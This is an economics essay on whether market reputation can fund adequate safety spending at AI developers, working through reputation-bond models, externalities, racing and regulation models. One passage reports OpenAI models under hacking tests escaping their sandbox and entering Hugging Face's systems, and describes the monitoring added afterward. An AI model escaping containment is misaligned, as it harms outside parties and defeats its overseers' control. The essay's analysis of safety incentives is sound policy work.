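# Can Market Reputation Alone Fund Adequate Safety Investment at AI Developers?

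## What safety work costs and who benefits from it

AI developers spend money on safety. They test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, monitor their behavior in use, and study how to keep more capable systems under human control. Each company still largely decides for itself how much to spend, and the money could instead go to making models more capable or to profit. Reputation is one reason to spend it on safety, since customers and investors may prefer a company they trust. The question is whether that preference alone can keep safety spending adequate at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

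A good reputation might fund some kinds of safety work well and others hardly at all, because they benefit different people. A bank that buys an AI assistant wants it to get figures right and keep account details private, and a developer known for both can charge the bank for them. But the bank, as a customer, gains almost nothing when the developer stops a stranger from using the model to design a virus.

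### Who gains

Customer safety is safety work that protects the people or companies who pay for an AI product. It includes making a legal research tool less likely to invent court cases, keeping one client's documents out of another client's answers, and stopping a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) from deleting a database its owner told it to clean up.

Third-party safety work protects people who are not customers. A developer does this work when it trains a model to refuse help with a biological weapon, when it blocks users from making sexual images of a real person without consent, or when it studies how a capable model might escape its operators' control. The paying customer often gets a slightly worse product. A virologist with legitimate reasons gets the same refusals as a terrorist, and a filter that screens every request adds cost and delay.

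Much safety work benefits both outsiders and a developer's clients. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. The intrusion affected an outsider, but a model that leaves its sandbox during a test might also move through a client's network, so better containment is worth something to clients too.

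Markets may underpay for safety work because of externalities and public goods. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. If a fraudster pays for a chatbot and uses it to empty a pensioner's account, the subscription fee does not reflect the pensioner's loss. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. A lower chance of an AI catastrophe is a public good. A customer who pays extra to a careful developer gets no more of it than a neighbour who pays nothing, so each customer has a reason to let others pay.

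Buyers' lack of information is a separate obstacle. A product has hidden quality when the seller knows something about it that the buyer cannot see at the time of purchase. Buyers often discover this quality through use. For example, a firm that runs an AI assistant for three months learns roughly how often it makes mistakes. A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example, since a driver whose car runs well still does not know whether it needed the new part. Nearly all buyers are similarly unable to judge a model's resistance to bioweapon misuse, because they will never test it and a year without an attack is very weak evidence.

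For reputation to encourage safety work, people must be able to find out what a developer does, and enough of those it does business with must care. Either condition can fail while the other holds. Buyers care a great deal about data security but may never learn of a leak. Anyone can see when a chatbot readily produces fake nude pictures, but a buyer who wants it for spreadsheets may not mind.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, would use the word "safety" more narrowly. He points out that safety is hard to separate from performance, and that competition already rewards safety where it helps a company win. In this debate, the word should therefore cover only the residual, the part of safety that does not contribute to performance. This definition clears up a common confusion, in which one person worries about engineered pandemics and another replies that many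 businesses want reliable software. Taken strictly, though, it also settles the question about reputation, because a market cannot reward what is defined as unrewarded. It seems better to treat the size of the residual as an empirical question. Reputation is one way it could shrink. If buyers start to shun developers whose models harm strangers, protecting strangers will contribute to performance.

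### What developers spend

Safety work requires compute, the processing power of specialised chips, as well as salaries. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety must then come from one of the other two uses. If it comes from customers, they lose service now. If it comes from capability research, better models and the services they would provide arrive later. On this view, a developer doing safety work mostly gives up other uses of its compute, and its accounts will not show that loss directly.

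In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a rare direct figure for the share of compute that goes to safety. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers only one week at one company. Anthropic also cautioned, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the whole effort. The caution is fair, since a researcher who spends a month reading a model's transcripts uses little compute but still draws a full salary.

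The 6% share gives a rough ceiling on Anthropic's annual spending on safety compute. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a pace of almost $40 billion a year. If all of that had gone to research and development, and if the July week was typical, 6% would be $2.4 billion a year. The true figure for safety compute is lower, since a good part of the total serves customers. Salaries are an additional cost.

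No total is available for OpenAI's safety spending, but one measure has a reported cost. After the Hugging Face breach, the company introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work, which Constantin reports adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Those delays may well have cost more than the monitoring, but it is hard for outsiders to estimate how much more. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's reported costs for 2025 at $34 billion, against revenue of $13.07 billion. A company whose costs exceed its revenue by this much funds its work, including safety, partly with investors' money, so its reputation with investors matters as well as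 its reputation with customers.

Headcounts are even less reliable. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people working on safety at the leading companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 full-time technical safety workers in the entire field, including universities and charities, with only 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The two counts are hard to reconcile, probably because they measure different jobs. People who research how to control future models, attack current models to find their weak points, or ban abusive accounts can all claim to work on safety.

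These figures don't separate work that protects customers from work that protects everyone else, which is the distinction that matters for reputation. A developer could double its safety budget, spend the increase on making its coding agent more reliable, and not reduce the risk to people who aren't its customers.

Outsiders cannot fill the gap themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, but keep much of this undisclosed. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job with its purpose and chip-hours, and publish the totals by type of work. They think a simple version would be too easy to game, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means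 6% of a company's compute, the error would be as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reports.

### How much would be adequate

By the usual economic standard, safety spending is adequate once another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, no matter who would have suffered it. Some risk will remain at that point, since no amount of spending would remove all of it. A company that considers only its own profit stops sooner, once another dollar would return less than a dollar to the company. Suppose $1 million of testing would prevent $3 million of expected harm, $400,000 of it to customers. The testing is worthwhile for society, but if customers will pay only for their own protection, the company loses at least $600,000 by doing it. Reputation closes this gap only if harm to people other than its customers would cost the company at least another $600,000 in lost sales,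 more expensive capital or departing staff.

For the most extreme harm there is an attempt at a number. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income a society should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and an amount *x* of risk reduction, and the probability of extinction falls with spending:

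$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}$$

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. The best *x* is where another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that dollar could buy.

Jones's baseline assumes a one-time risk of 1% that arrives in ten years. It also assumes that half of this risk is avoidable and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, in line with the figure US agencies use for safety rules, and gives future generations no weight. With these inputs, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Because all the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random. The best amount averaged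 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%.

The model's recommended spending depends mostly on how large the risk is and how effectively spending reduces it. Halving the risk lowers the baseline recommendation to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the recommendation falls to 5.9%. At a risk of 0.1%, recommended spending is zero.

However, the baseline has a problem, which readers can check using the paper's own numbers. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In Jones's results, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count ten years of risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption. If it counted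 all ten years of lost consumption, the first dollar spent would avoid only about 40 cents of harm, so the best amount to spend would be zero. The simulation averages presumably have the same error.

The argument for large spending can still hold after this correction, but it requires a higher estimate of the risk than 1%, which was meant to be conservative. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If the risk is 5% and the rest of the corrected calculation stays the same, the first dollar spent prevents about two dollars of harm, and the best amount to spend is around 8% of GDP a year. The first dollar breaks even at a risk of roughly 2.4%.

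The other weak spot is the assumed effectiveness of safety spending. Nobody knows what a year's GDP would achieve. For a field of a few hundred people, it is more useful to ask what the next billion dollars would achieve, which could be far more than a smooth curve implies. In Gan's simulations, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% or, when the starting risk is lower, from 25% to 14%. These figures also rest more on modelling assumptions than on measurements.

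Actual spending is small next to any of the positive answers. Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) puts one percent of US GDP at roughly $290 billion a year (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). The $2.4 billion ceiling for Anthropic's safety compute is less than a hundredth of that. Even Anthropic's entire annual compute bill and OpenAI's total 2025 costs together come to only about a quarter of the $290 billion.

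So Jones's figure cannot serve as a target for any one company, because it covers spending by a whole society, including governments, and no developer could raise that much through its reputation. The marginal test, whether another dollar of safety spending is worth it, is the part relevant to reputation. Someone who accepts the researchers' estimates should conclude that developers are spending far below the point where another dollar stops being worth it. Someone who puts the risk under 2% and shares Jones's view of effectiveness cannot draw that conclusion from this model, though the model also leaves out fraud, hacking, abusive imagery and every other harm short of extinction.

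Jones attributes underinvestment in safety to the "huge externalities" of AI labs' actions, and says the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Bengio and colleagues, who had guidance from more than 100 experts, some of them nominated by governments and international organisations, also describe a market failure. They write that companies may not have enough reason to invest in preventing potential harms because many of those harms fall on third parties. For example, the cost of developing a product doesn't include the harm to victims of non-consensual intimate imagery. They add that cautious firms may fall behind faster rivals, and that it is unclear how far existing liability law applies. They say only that companies may underinvest, without estimating by how much, and the published spending data would not support a much stronger claim.

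They also argue that incentives to invest in safety are weakest when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Those conditions would make it hard to sue a developer, and they make it just as hard for the harm to damage the developer's reputation. A customer whose files were wiped by an AI agent can switch to another developer. But if a novice uses several chatbots and one with poor safeguards helps them get a little further with a pathogen, the public may never learn which one it was.

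## How a good reputation can pay for quality

A seller that disappoints its customers can lose their future business, and the fear of that loss can keep it honest. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when that fear is strong enough. They left out courts and regulators and assumed that managers care only about money. In their model, buyers cannot check quality before they pay, so a seller could promise high quality and save money by delivering something worse. The seller will keep its promise only if the future profit it would lose by cheating is worth more than what it would gain.

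In a perfectly competitive market, the price falls until it just covers the cost of production, so a seller loses no future profit by cheating on quality. It will cheat even if every buyer finds out at once and never comes back. Buyers can foresee this, so they refuse to pay for high quality, and nobody makes it. High quality survives only if buyers keep paying a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

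Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, showed that the same premium also repays a seller for the cost of earning its good name. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a formula for the lowest price at which a seller stays honest:

$$p = c_H + r\,(c_H - c_L)$$

Here *c*<sub>H</sub> is the cost of making the good version, *c*<sub>L</sub> is the cost of the worst version that buyers will accept or the law allows, and *r* is the interest rate over the time between purchases. Suppose the good version costs $100, the bad one costs $60, and the interest rate is 10%. The price must be at least $104. At that price, a seller who cheats saves $40 once but gives up $4 in every later period, which is also worth $40 at 10% interest. A newcomer whom nobody trusts yet must first sell its good product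 at $60. It loses $40 on that sale, and the later $4 premiums are a 10% return on the loss.

A seller can have something to lose even if it reports no profit. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Allen, 1984) describes markets where the price equals average cost but exceeds the cost of serving one more customer. This matters for AI developers that lose money overall, as OpenAI does, because a subscriber who pays more than it costs to answer their questions still helps cover the cost of training. The profit at risk is the revenue the developer would lose if customers left, minus the costs it would no longer have.

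Money that a company has already spent can also work as collateral. Klein and Leffler's examples are an expensive sign, an advertising campaign, and a machine that would be hard to resell. If buyers leave, the owner cannot get the money back. A trained AI model is similar, because its developer recovers the cost only if customers keep using it. Data-center chips are weaker collateral, because the developer could easily rent them to another company.

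### A condition for cutting safety work

The same reasoning gives a condition for a whole company. Suppose a developer earns a margin of *π* a year after paying for its safety work, and could save *s* a year by cutting some of that work. Each year, the cuts are discovered with probability *q*. If they are, the company permanently loses a share *L* of its margin and does the full safety work from then on. The interest rate is *r*.

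Cutting for one year gains *s*. It also brings a probability *q* of losing *L*π in every later year, and a permanent loss of *L*π a year is worth *L*π/*r* today. Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

$$\frac{qL\pi}{r} \ge s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \pi \ge \frac{rs}{qL}$$

If cutting quality for one year is unprofitable, cutting it for longer is too, because a company that goes undetected faces the same choice again the next year. When exposure is certain and every customer leaves (*q* = *L* = 1), the required margin is *rs*, which is Shapiro's premium.

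As an illustration rather than an estimate, suppose the company would save $1 billion a year by cutting safety work, and the interest rate is 10%. If the cuts are certain to be exposed within the year and the company would then lose all its business, a margin of $100 million a year is enough to deter them. If the yearly chance of exposure is only 5%, the required margin rises to $2 billion a year. If exposure also costs the company only a fifth of its margin, the required margin is $10 billion a year, a hundred times the first figure, even though the savings from cutting safety work are the same.

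Shapiro's working paper gives safety features as an example of quality that is hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers of the $100 product had only a 5% chance per period of noticing that it was really the $60 version, the premium would have to rise from $4 to $80. Many buyers would rather have the cheap version than pay $180, so the better version might disappear from the market.

Reputation can reward quality even when buyers judge it imperfectly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied customers who can judge a product only roughly even after using it. High-quality firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. This fits much of customer safety well. A law firm may not know a research tool's true error rate, but after finding three invented court cases it will probably switch to another tool and tell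 other firms why. Ordinary users get no such experience of a developer's protections against bioweapon misuse.

Delay weakens the incentive to maintain quality even when exposure is certain. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found that reputation works only imperfectly because it rewards quality with a lag. In the $1 billion example, if the cuts are certain to come out and the company then loses all its business, but only after ten years, the required margin rises from $100 million to about $1.6 billion, because the company keeps ten years of savings before it loses anything. The delayed and hard-to-trace harms that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes therefore weaken reputation both by postponing exposure and by making it less likely.

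### When the market may not last

So far we have assumed that the company expects to stay in business indefinitely. Klein and Leffler point out in a footnote that reputation fails completely if everyone knows when a company will close. In its last year the company has no future sales to protect, so it cheats. Buyers know this and won't pay for quality that year, which leaves the company nothing to protect in the year before, and so on back to the present. If the closing date is uncertain, reputation can still work, but less well.

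Suppose there is a yearly chance *h* that the market ends, or changes so much that today's reputation no longer matters. A dollar of margin due next year then arrives only with probability 1 − *h*. This has the same effect as a higher interest rate, so *r* in the condition becomes

$$\frac{r+h}{1-h}$$

With *r* = 10% and *h* = 10%, the effective rate is about 22%. With *h* = 20% it is 37.5%. The margins needed to protect $1 billion a year of safety work rise in proportion:

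| Chance of exposure per year (*q*) | Share of margin lost (*L*) | *h* = 0 | *h* = 10% | *h* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $0.1 billion | $0.22 billion | $0.38 billion |
| 5% | 100% | $2 billion | $4.4 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 5% | 20% | $10 billion | $22 billion | $37.5 billion |

A race to a decisive technology makes *h* large. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) collects statements by the heads of the leading AI companies describing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) as a turning point for humanity. A manager who expects a rival to reach it within five years and dominate the market from then on has little reason to protect customer relationships that would pay off in year eight.

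The race also raises the gain from cutting safety spending. If a developer moves $1 billion from safety to capability research, and that research raises its chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by one percentage point, the research is worth $10 billion and every figure in the table goes up tenfold.

The effect may be smaller than this. A reputation might survive the transformation, or even matter more after it, if governments and large companies will give important work only to a developer they trust. In that case *h* should be close to zero. Growing demand also lowers the premium a firm needs, as Klein and Leffler note, because most of the profit it would lose is still in the future. In the $10 billion case, with *h* at zero, a margin that grows by 5% a year forever cuts the requirement roughly in half. AI developers have lately grown far faster than that, but growth strengthens the incentive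 only if it depends on customers who would leave after a scandal, and not if it comes from winning the race regardless of what customers think.

### A company cannot lose more than it is worth

Even a company with a long future has a limited amount to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed this limit for legal liability. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because they would lose everything either way. Shavell's business example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on running it safely.

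In Shavell's model, the best level of care *x* minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)ℓ, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and ℓ is the damage. An injurer with assets *y* smaller than ℓ can lose only *y*. If it must pay for any harm it causes, it takes more care the richer it is, and it takes none if it is poor enough.

Reputation has the same ceiling. In the condition above, *L* cannot exceed 1, so a company can lose at most the value of its future margins. Lawsuits do not raise this maximum, because damages and lost customers reduce the value of the same company. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its models carry a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. A program costing $1 billion a year would remove the risk, preventing $10 billion of expected harm a year. But even if everyone would know who was to blame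 and every customer would leave, the developer's own expected loss is only 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million a year, so the program would not pay for itself.

Trout tested whether AI developers could pay a sudden $20 billion liability, using figures from mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would plausibly go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors, unless the disaster deterred them. Those figures are already old. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $2 billion, a small fraction of what it now spends on compute.

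The leading start-ups are therefore probably better able to survive a $20 billion bill than they were. But Trout chose that amount because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not as an estimate of the damage AI could do. A pandemic can cost trillions, which no AI developer could pay.

### Whether customers mind

The share *L* also depends on whether customers care about the harm. Clients who would leave if their files leaked may well stay after a fraud against strangers.

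Some customers care about strangers, and some will pay to help them. *Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) models a market where companies can bundle an ordinary product with a contribution to a public good, such as cleaner air. Some customers value the public good and the rest are indifferent. Competition produces two versions of the product. The plain one sells at cost, and the ethical one sells for more, with the extra exactly covering the contribution. Companies can therefore act ethically in a competitive market without losing money, which skeptics had doubted.

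The market provides too little of the public good because each customer who cares counts only their own benefit. If *f* is the value one such customer places on the public good, α is the cost of a unit, and *n* customers care, the market stops where *f*′ = α, while the best level for those customers together is where *n f*′ = α. With a million such customers, the market stops when one more dollar would still produce a million dollars of benefit to the group. The market provides only as much as voluntary donations would. Adding a "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from their own good deed, leaves the result essentially unchanged.

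Besley and Ghatak assume in their main result that companies deliver the contributions they announce, so the shortfall does not come from deception, and better information alone would not remove it. They also cite British data from 2005 in which 83% of consumers intended to act ethically on a regular basis, but around 5% consistently made ethical purchases.

This model probably understates *L* in one respect, because it covers only steady payments for a public good, and a scandal may provoke a stronger reaction. People boycott companies out of anger, without calculating their own benefit. Business customers may fear that the scandal will damage their own brand, or infer that a developer careless with strangers is careless with client data too. In that last case, the developer loses customers for harming outsiders even if none of those customers cares about the outsiders. Studies of share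 prices after corporate misconduct offer some evidence of how large *L* is in practice.

### Profit as a bond

The best argument for relying on reputation holds even if customers won't pay extra for safety. Any profit a company could lose through a scandal acts as a bond, a sum it forfeits if it misbehaves, whatever the source of the profit. For example, a developer may earn high margins only because its models write the best code, but those margins still give it a reason to avoid a safety scandal if one would drive away some of its customers.

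The bond is huge for a very large company. Under the same pessimistic assumptions of a 5% yearly chance of exposure and a 20% loss, a company worth $1 trillion loses $10 billion in expected value for each year it cuts safety work. It should therefore not make cuts that save less than that a year. Trout put the market values of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the low trillions in mid-2025. Klein and Leffler add that a company with many products risks sales of all of them on the quality of each one, if buyers disappointed by one product also avoid the others. A scandal at Google DeepMind could then hurt Google's search and cloud businesses, which are worth far more than its chatbot subscriptions.

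Some evidence from other industries suggests that companies with more to lose are more careful. Trout cites research, including a study of airlines, which found that firms with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. The bond argument predicts this, but a struggling airline may also lack the money for maintenance. Trout considers the evidence for the judgment-proof effect strong for environmental damage, based on research on long-term hazards and oil drilling.

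The prospect of future profits can also make a company less careful. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which owners want their firm to survive so they can collect its later profits. They take more care than their current assets would justify, sometimes more than is efficient, if an accident is the main threat to survival, but less if the main threat is poor earnings, because spending on care brings bankruptcy closer. Trout thinks most AI start-ups face the second threat, since they worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare catastrophe. On this view, the bond works best for established and very profitable developers, and worst for those that depend on the next funding round.

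A large bond is not enough by itself, because the temptation to cheat may grow with it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models markets in which AI agents sell services and can start afresh under a new identity. It identifies conditions under which a better reputation makes cheating more tempting, because there is more trust to exploit. This result does not apply directly to a frontier developer, which cannot easily change its name, but some of a developer's safety costs do rise with its business. For example, the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring grows with the amount of work it covers, so doubling that work would double the savings from switching the monitoring off. Whether reputation protects such spending therefore depends on the ratio of the savings to the margin. At *q* = 5%, *L* = 20% and *r* = 10%, reputation protects safety work costing up to a tenth of the margin, whether that margin is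 $1 billion or $100 billion. Growth helps more with basic safety research, which costs about the same however many customers a company has.

A high share price can also overstate the size of the bond. Investors are partly paying for the chance that the company wins the race to general AI. If winning depends mainly on chips and research talent, a scandal among today's customers might barely reduce the value of that chance.

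The bond also has to be large enough for each kind of safety work separately, because *q* and *L* differ between them. Suppose a developer with a margin of $5 billion could save $1 billion a year by cutting reliability tests for its coding agent. Customers would probably notice, so assume a 50% yearly chance of exposure and a loss of 40% of the margin. Keeping the tests is then profitable for any company with a margin above $500 million, so this developer keeps them. It could save another $1 billion a year by weakening its safeguards against biological misuse, with a 5% yearly chance of exposure and a loss of 20% of the margin. Keeping those safeguards is profitable only for a company with a margin above $10 billion, so the developer weakens them. Reputation would protect the safeguards only if the developer's margin doubled or the yearly chance of exposure rose to 10%, which disclosure rules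 might achieve.

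## How competition changes what AI companies spend on safety

Competition gives an AI developer reasons to spend both more and less on safety. Customers who can choose among several developers can punish a careless one by leaving, but a developer with rivals close behind also loses more by moving slowly.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described the usual reasons companies make safe products. Customers pay less for dangerous ones, courts make companies compensate the people they injure, and regulators ban the worst practices. All three, who worked at OpenAI at the time, thought these pressures were weaker for AI than for other industries, partly because buyers can't easily see how safe a product is and harms are hard to trace. They added that even a developer may fail to predict how its model will go wrong, that regulators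 often lack the technical knowledge they need, and that companies can move abroad to avoid regulation.

Competition can add a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Suppose two developers earn $10 billion each if both are careful and $4 billion each if both cut safety work to move faster. If only one cuts, it earns $12 billion and the careful one earns $1 billion. Each developer earns more by cutting, whatever the other does, so both end up with $4 billion.

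More generally, let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful pays if

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

where *a* is a developer's profit if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it cuts, and *d* if both cut. Reputation can help by lowering *c* and *d*. If customers would take $2.5 billion away from any developer that cuts safety work, being careful pays once a developer thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. But customers may have nowhere to go if both developers are careless. If a developer loses the $2.5 billion only when its rival is careful, it must be at least 86% sure of the rival before being careful pays.

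Companies in other industries also gain from being first, yet most do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation for drug makers is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. They also acknowledge that being first may not matter much in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research, and they present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. Cooperation is also easier when the same companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can retaliate later if another does not cooperate.

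### When accidents cost a client money

Competition can also push safety spending up. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the provider's reputation does not suffer. The model therefore shows how far client firms' reputations can fund a provider's safety work.

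The provider moves first and chooses *n*, the amount of safety data it trains the model on. Each client bargains with the provider over an access fee, then decides how much safety data of its own, *k*, to add. Finally, the clients compete for consumers by choosing how much to produce. Everyone foresees the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last one.

Each unit that a client produces costs it

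$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the accident cost that more data can reduce. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents become rarer as the amount of data grows. The exponent ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the client's task. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's data points are as useful as 100 of the client's own.

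A client adds data until the next data point would cost more than it saves. This gives the rule

$$k^* = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho}), \qquad k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

The client wants a total safety level of *k*<sub>m</sub>, subtracts *n*<sup>ρ</sup>, which the provider has already supplied, and buys the rest, *k*\*. The client pays λ per data point, and *A* measures how much profit the client loses when its unit cost rises. A client that wants 500 points buys 400 if its provider's data is worth 100, and none if that data is worth 500 or more.

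Reputation enters the model through *b*, the cost of an accident to the client. If β is 1, doubling *b* makes clients want about 41% more safety. But harm to strangers adds to *b* only if consumers, courts or regulators make the client pay for it.

Tsoy finds that competing clients spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, whose losses it ignores. For example, with five clients, β = 1, and moderately similar products (γ = 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that each client wants about 53% more safety than a cartel of the same five would choose.

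Adding competitors lowers the safety level each client wants, because each client has fewer sales and so saves less money by preventing accidents. With the same values of β and γ, increasing the number of clients from two to ten reduces that level by a third.

### Why the provider does too little

While clients still buy safety data of their own, extra work by the provider saves them money without changing the final level of safety. The provider recovers only part of that saving through its fee, and the part depends on its bargaining power φ, a number between 0 and 1. With *m* clients, a flat subscription fee and a cost of λ<sub>p</sub> per data point, the provider chooses

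$$n = \left(\frac{\phi\, m\, \rho\, \lambda}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

The amount that would maximize the industry's profit, given how clients respond, is the same expression without φ. The provider therefore supplies a fraction φ<sup>1/(1−ρ)</sup> of that amount. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the provider supplies a quarter. The shortfall grows as the provider's data becomes more useful to clients. At ρ = 0.8, with φ still 0.5, the exponent is 5 and the provider supplies about 3%. Together, the clients would pay the provider to supply more, but each bargains separately, so the buyers also have a collective action problem.

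Total safety does not fall in this case, because clients fill the gap up to *k*<sub>m</sub>, though they pay more for it than necessary. Total safety can fall short when the industry would do best with a provider that supplied more than *k*<sub>m</sub> by itself, for instance because its data is very cheap. No client wants more than *k*<sub>m</sub>, so none would make up the difference. Competition makes clients value the provider's work more, so whether there is a shortfall depends on how strongly they compete. With φ and γ both at 0.5, total safety in this second case is below the industry optimum with two or three clients and above it with five or more.

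If an AI provider skimps on safety, its clients can do only some of the missing work themselves. A travel agency can train a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it cannot stop the provider's unreleased model from escaping during a test.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that become rarer as safety data grows. The paper's main measure of welfare combines profits with consumers' gains from the products, but omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. An appendix includes this harm, but it doesn't always justify more safety spending, because safer AI lowers the clients' costs, so they sell more, and some accidents would happen even with a perfectly trained model. Neither calculation includes harm to people who are not consumers.

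Another appendix covers several providers. Safety spending stays the same and fees fall, because a rival's only effect is to give clients a better alternative when they bargain. But this version assumes that clients are matched with providers in advance and that switching is costly, so providers never race to release a better model. The result is therefore weak evidence about competition between OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier.

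### Minimum standards, fines and subsidies

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for the clients' finished products has no effect if it is below the level they already choose. A higher minimum raises total safety, and the provider does not cut its own safety work in response. A minimum for the provider is less effective while clients still invest, because they spend less as the provider spends more. It raises total safety only if it forces the provider above *k*<sub>m</sub>, although a moderate minimum can still reduce the cost of reaching the same level of safety.

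Fines raise *b*, just as a larger reputational loss would, so they increase total safety. Subsidies also increase it if they go to the clients while the clients still buy safety data, and to the provider once the clients have stopped. Strict standards and heavy fines reduce profits, and could lead clients to avoid AI or the provider to leave the market. Subsidies avoid this but cost public money. All these results assume perfect enforcement. Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from clients to the provider changes only the fee, which rises to cover it.

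A weak standard does harm in a different model, presented in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). A general-purpose developer builds an AI system, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Each can add performance and safety, at a cost that grows with the square of what it adds, and they split the revenue in fixed shares.

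In Laufer and colleagues' basic example, the developer and the specialist split revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which it already exceeds, the developer can add no safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. Doing so saves the developer 0.0625 in costs and loses it only 0.05 in revenue, so it adds none, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way. The researchers prove that every game with this cost structure has some weak minimum on the specialist that lowers safety, as long as both companies would have added some performance and some safety without regulation.

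A strong standard for both companies works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles, and the profit each company makes from safety rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Neither would do this voluntarily because it could not trust the other to do its part, but the rule assures each that the other will.

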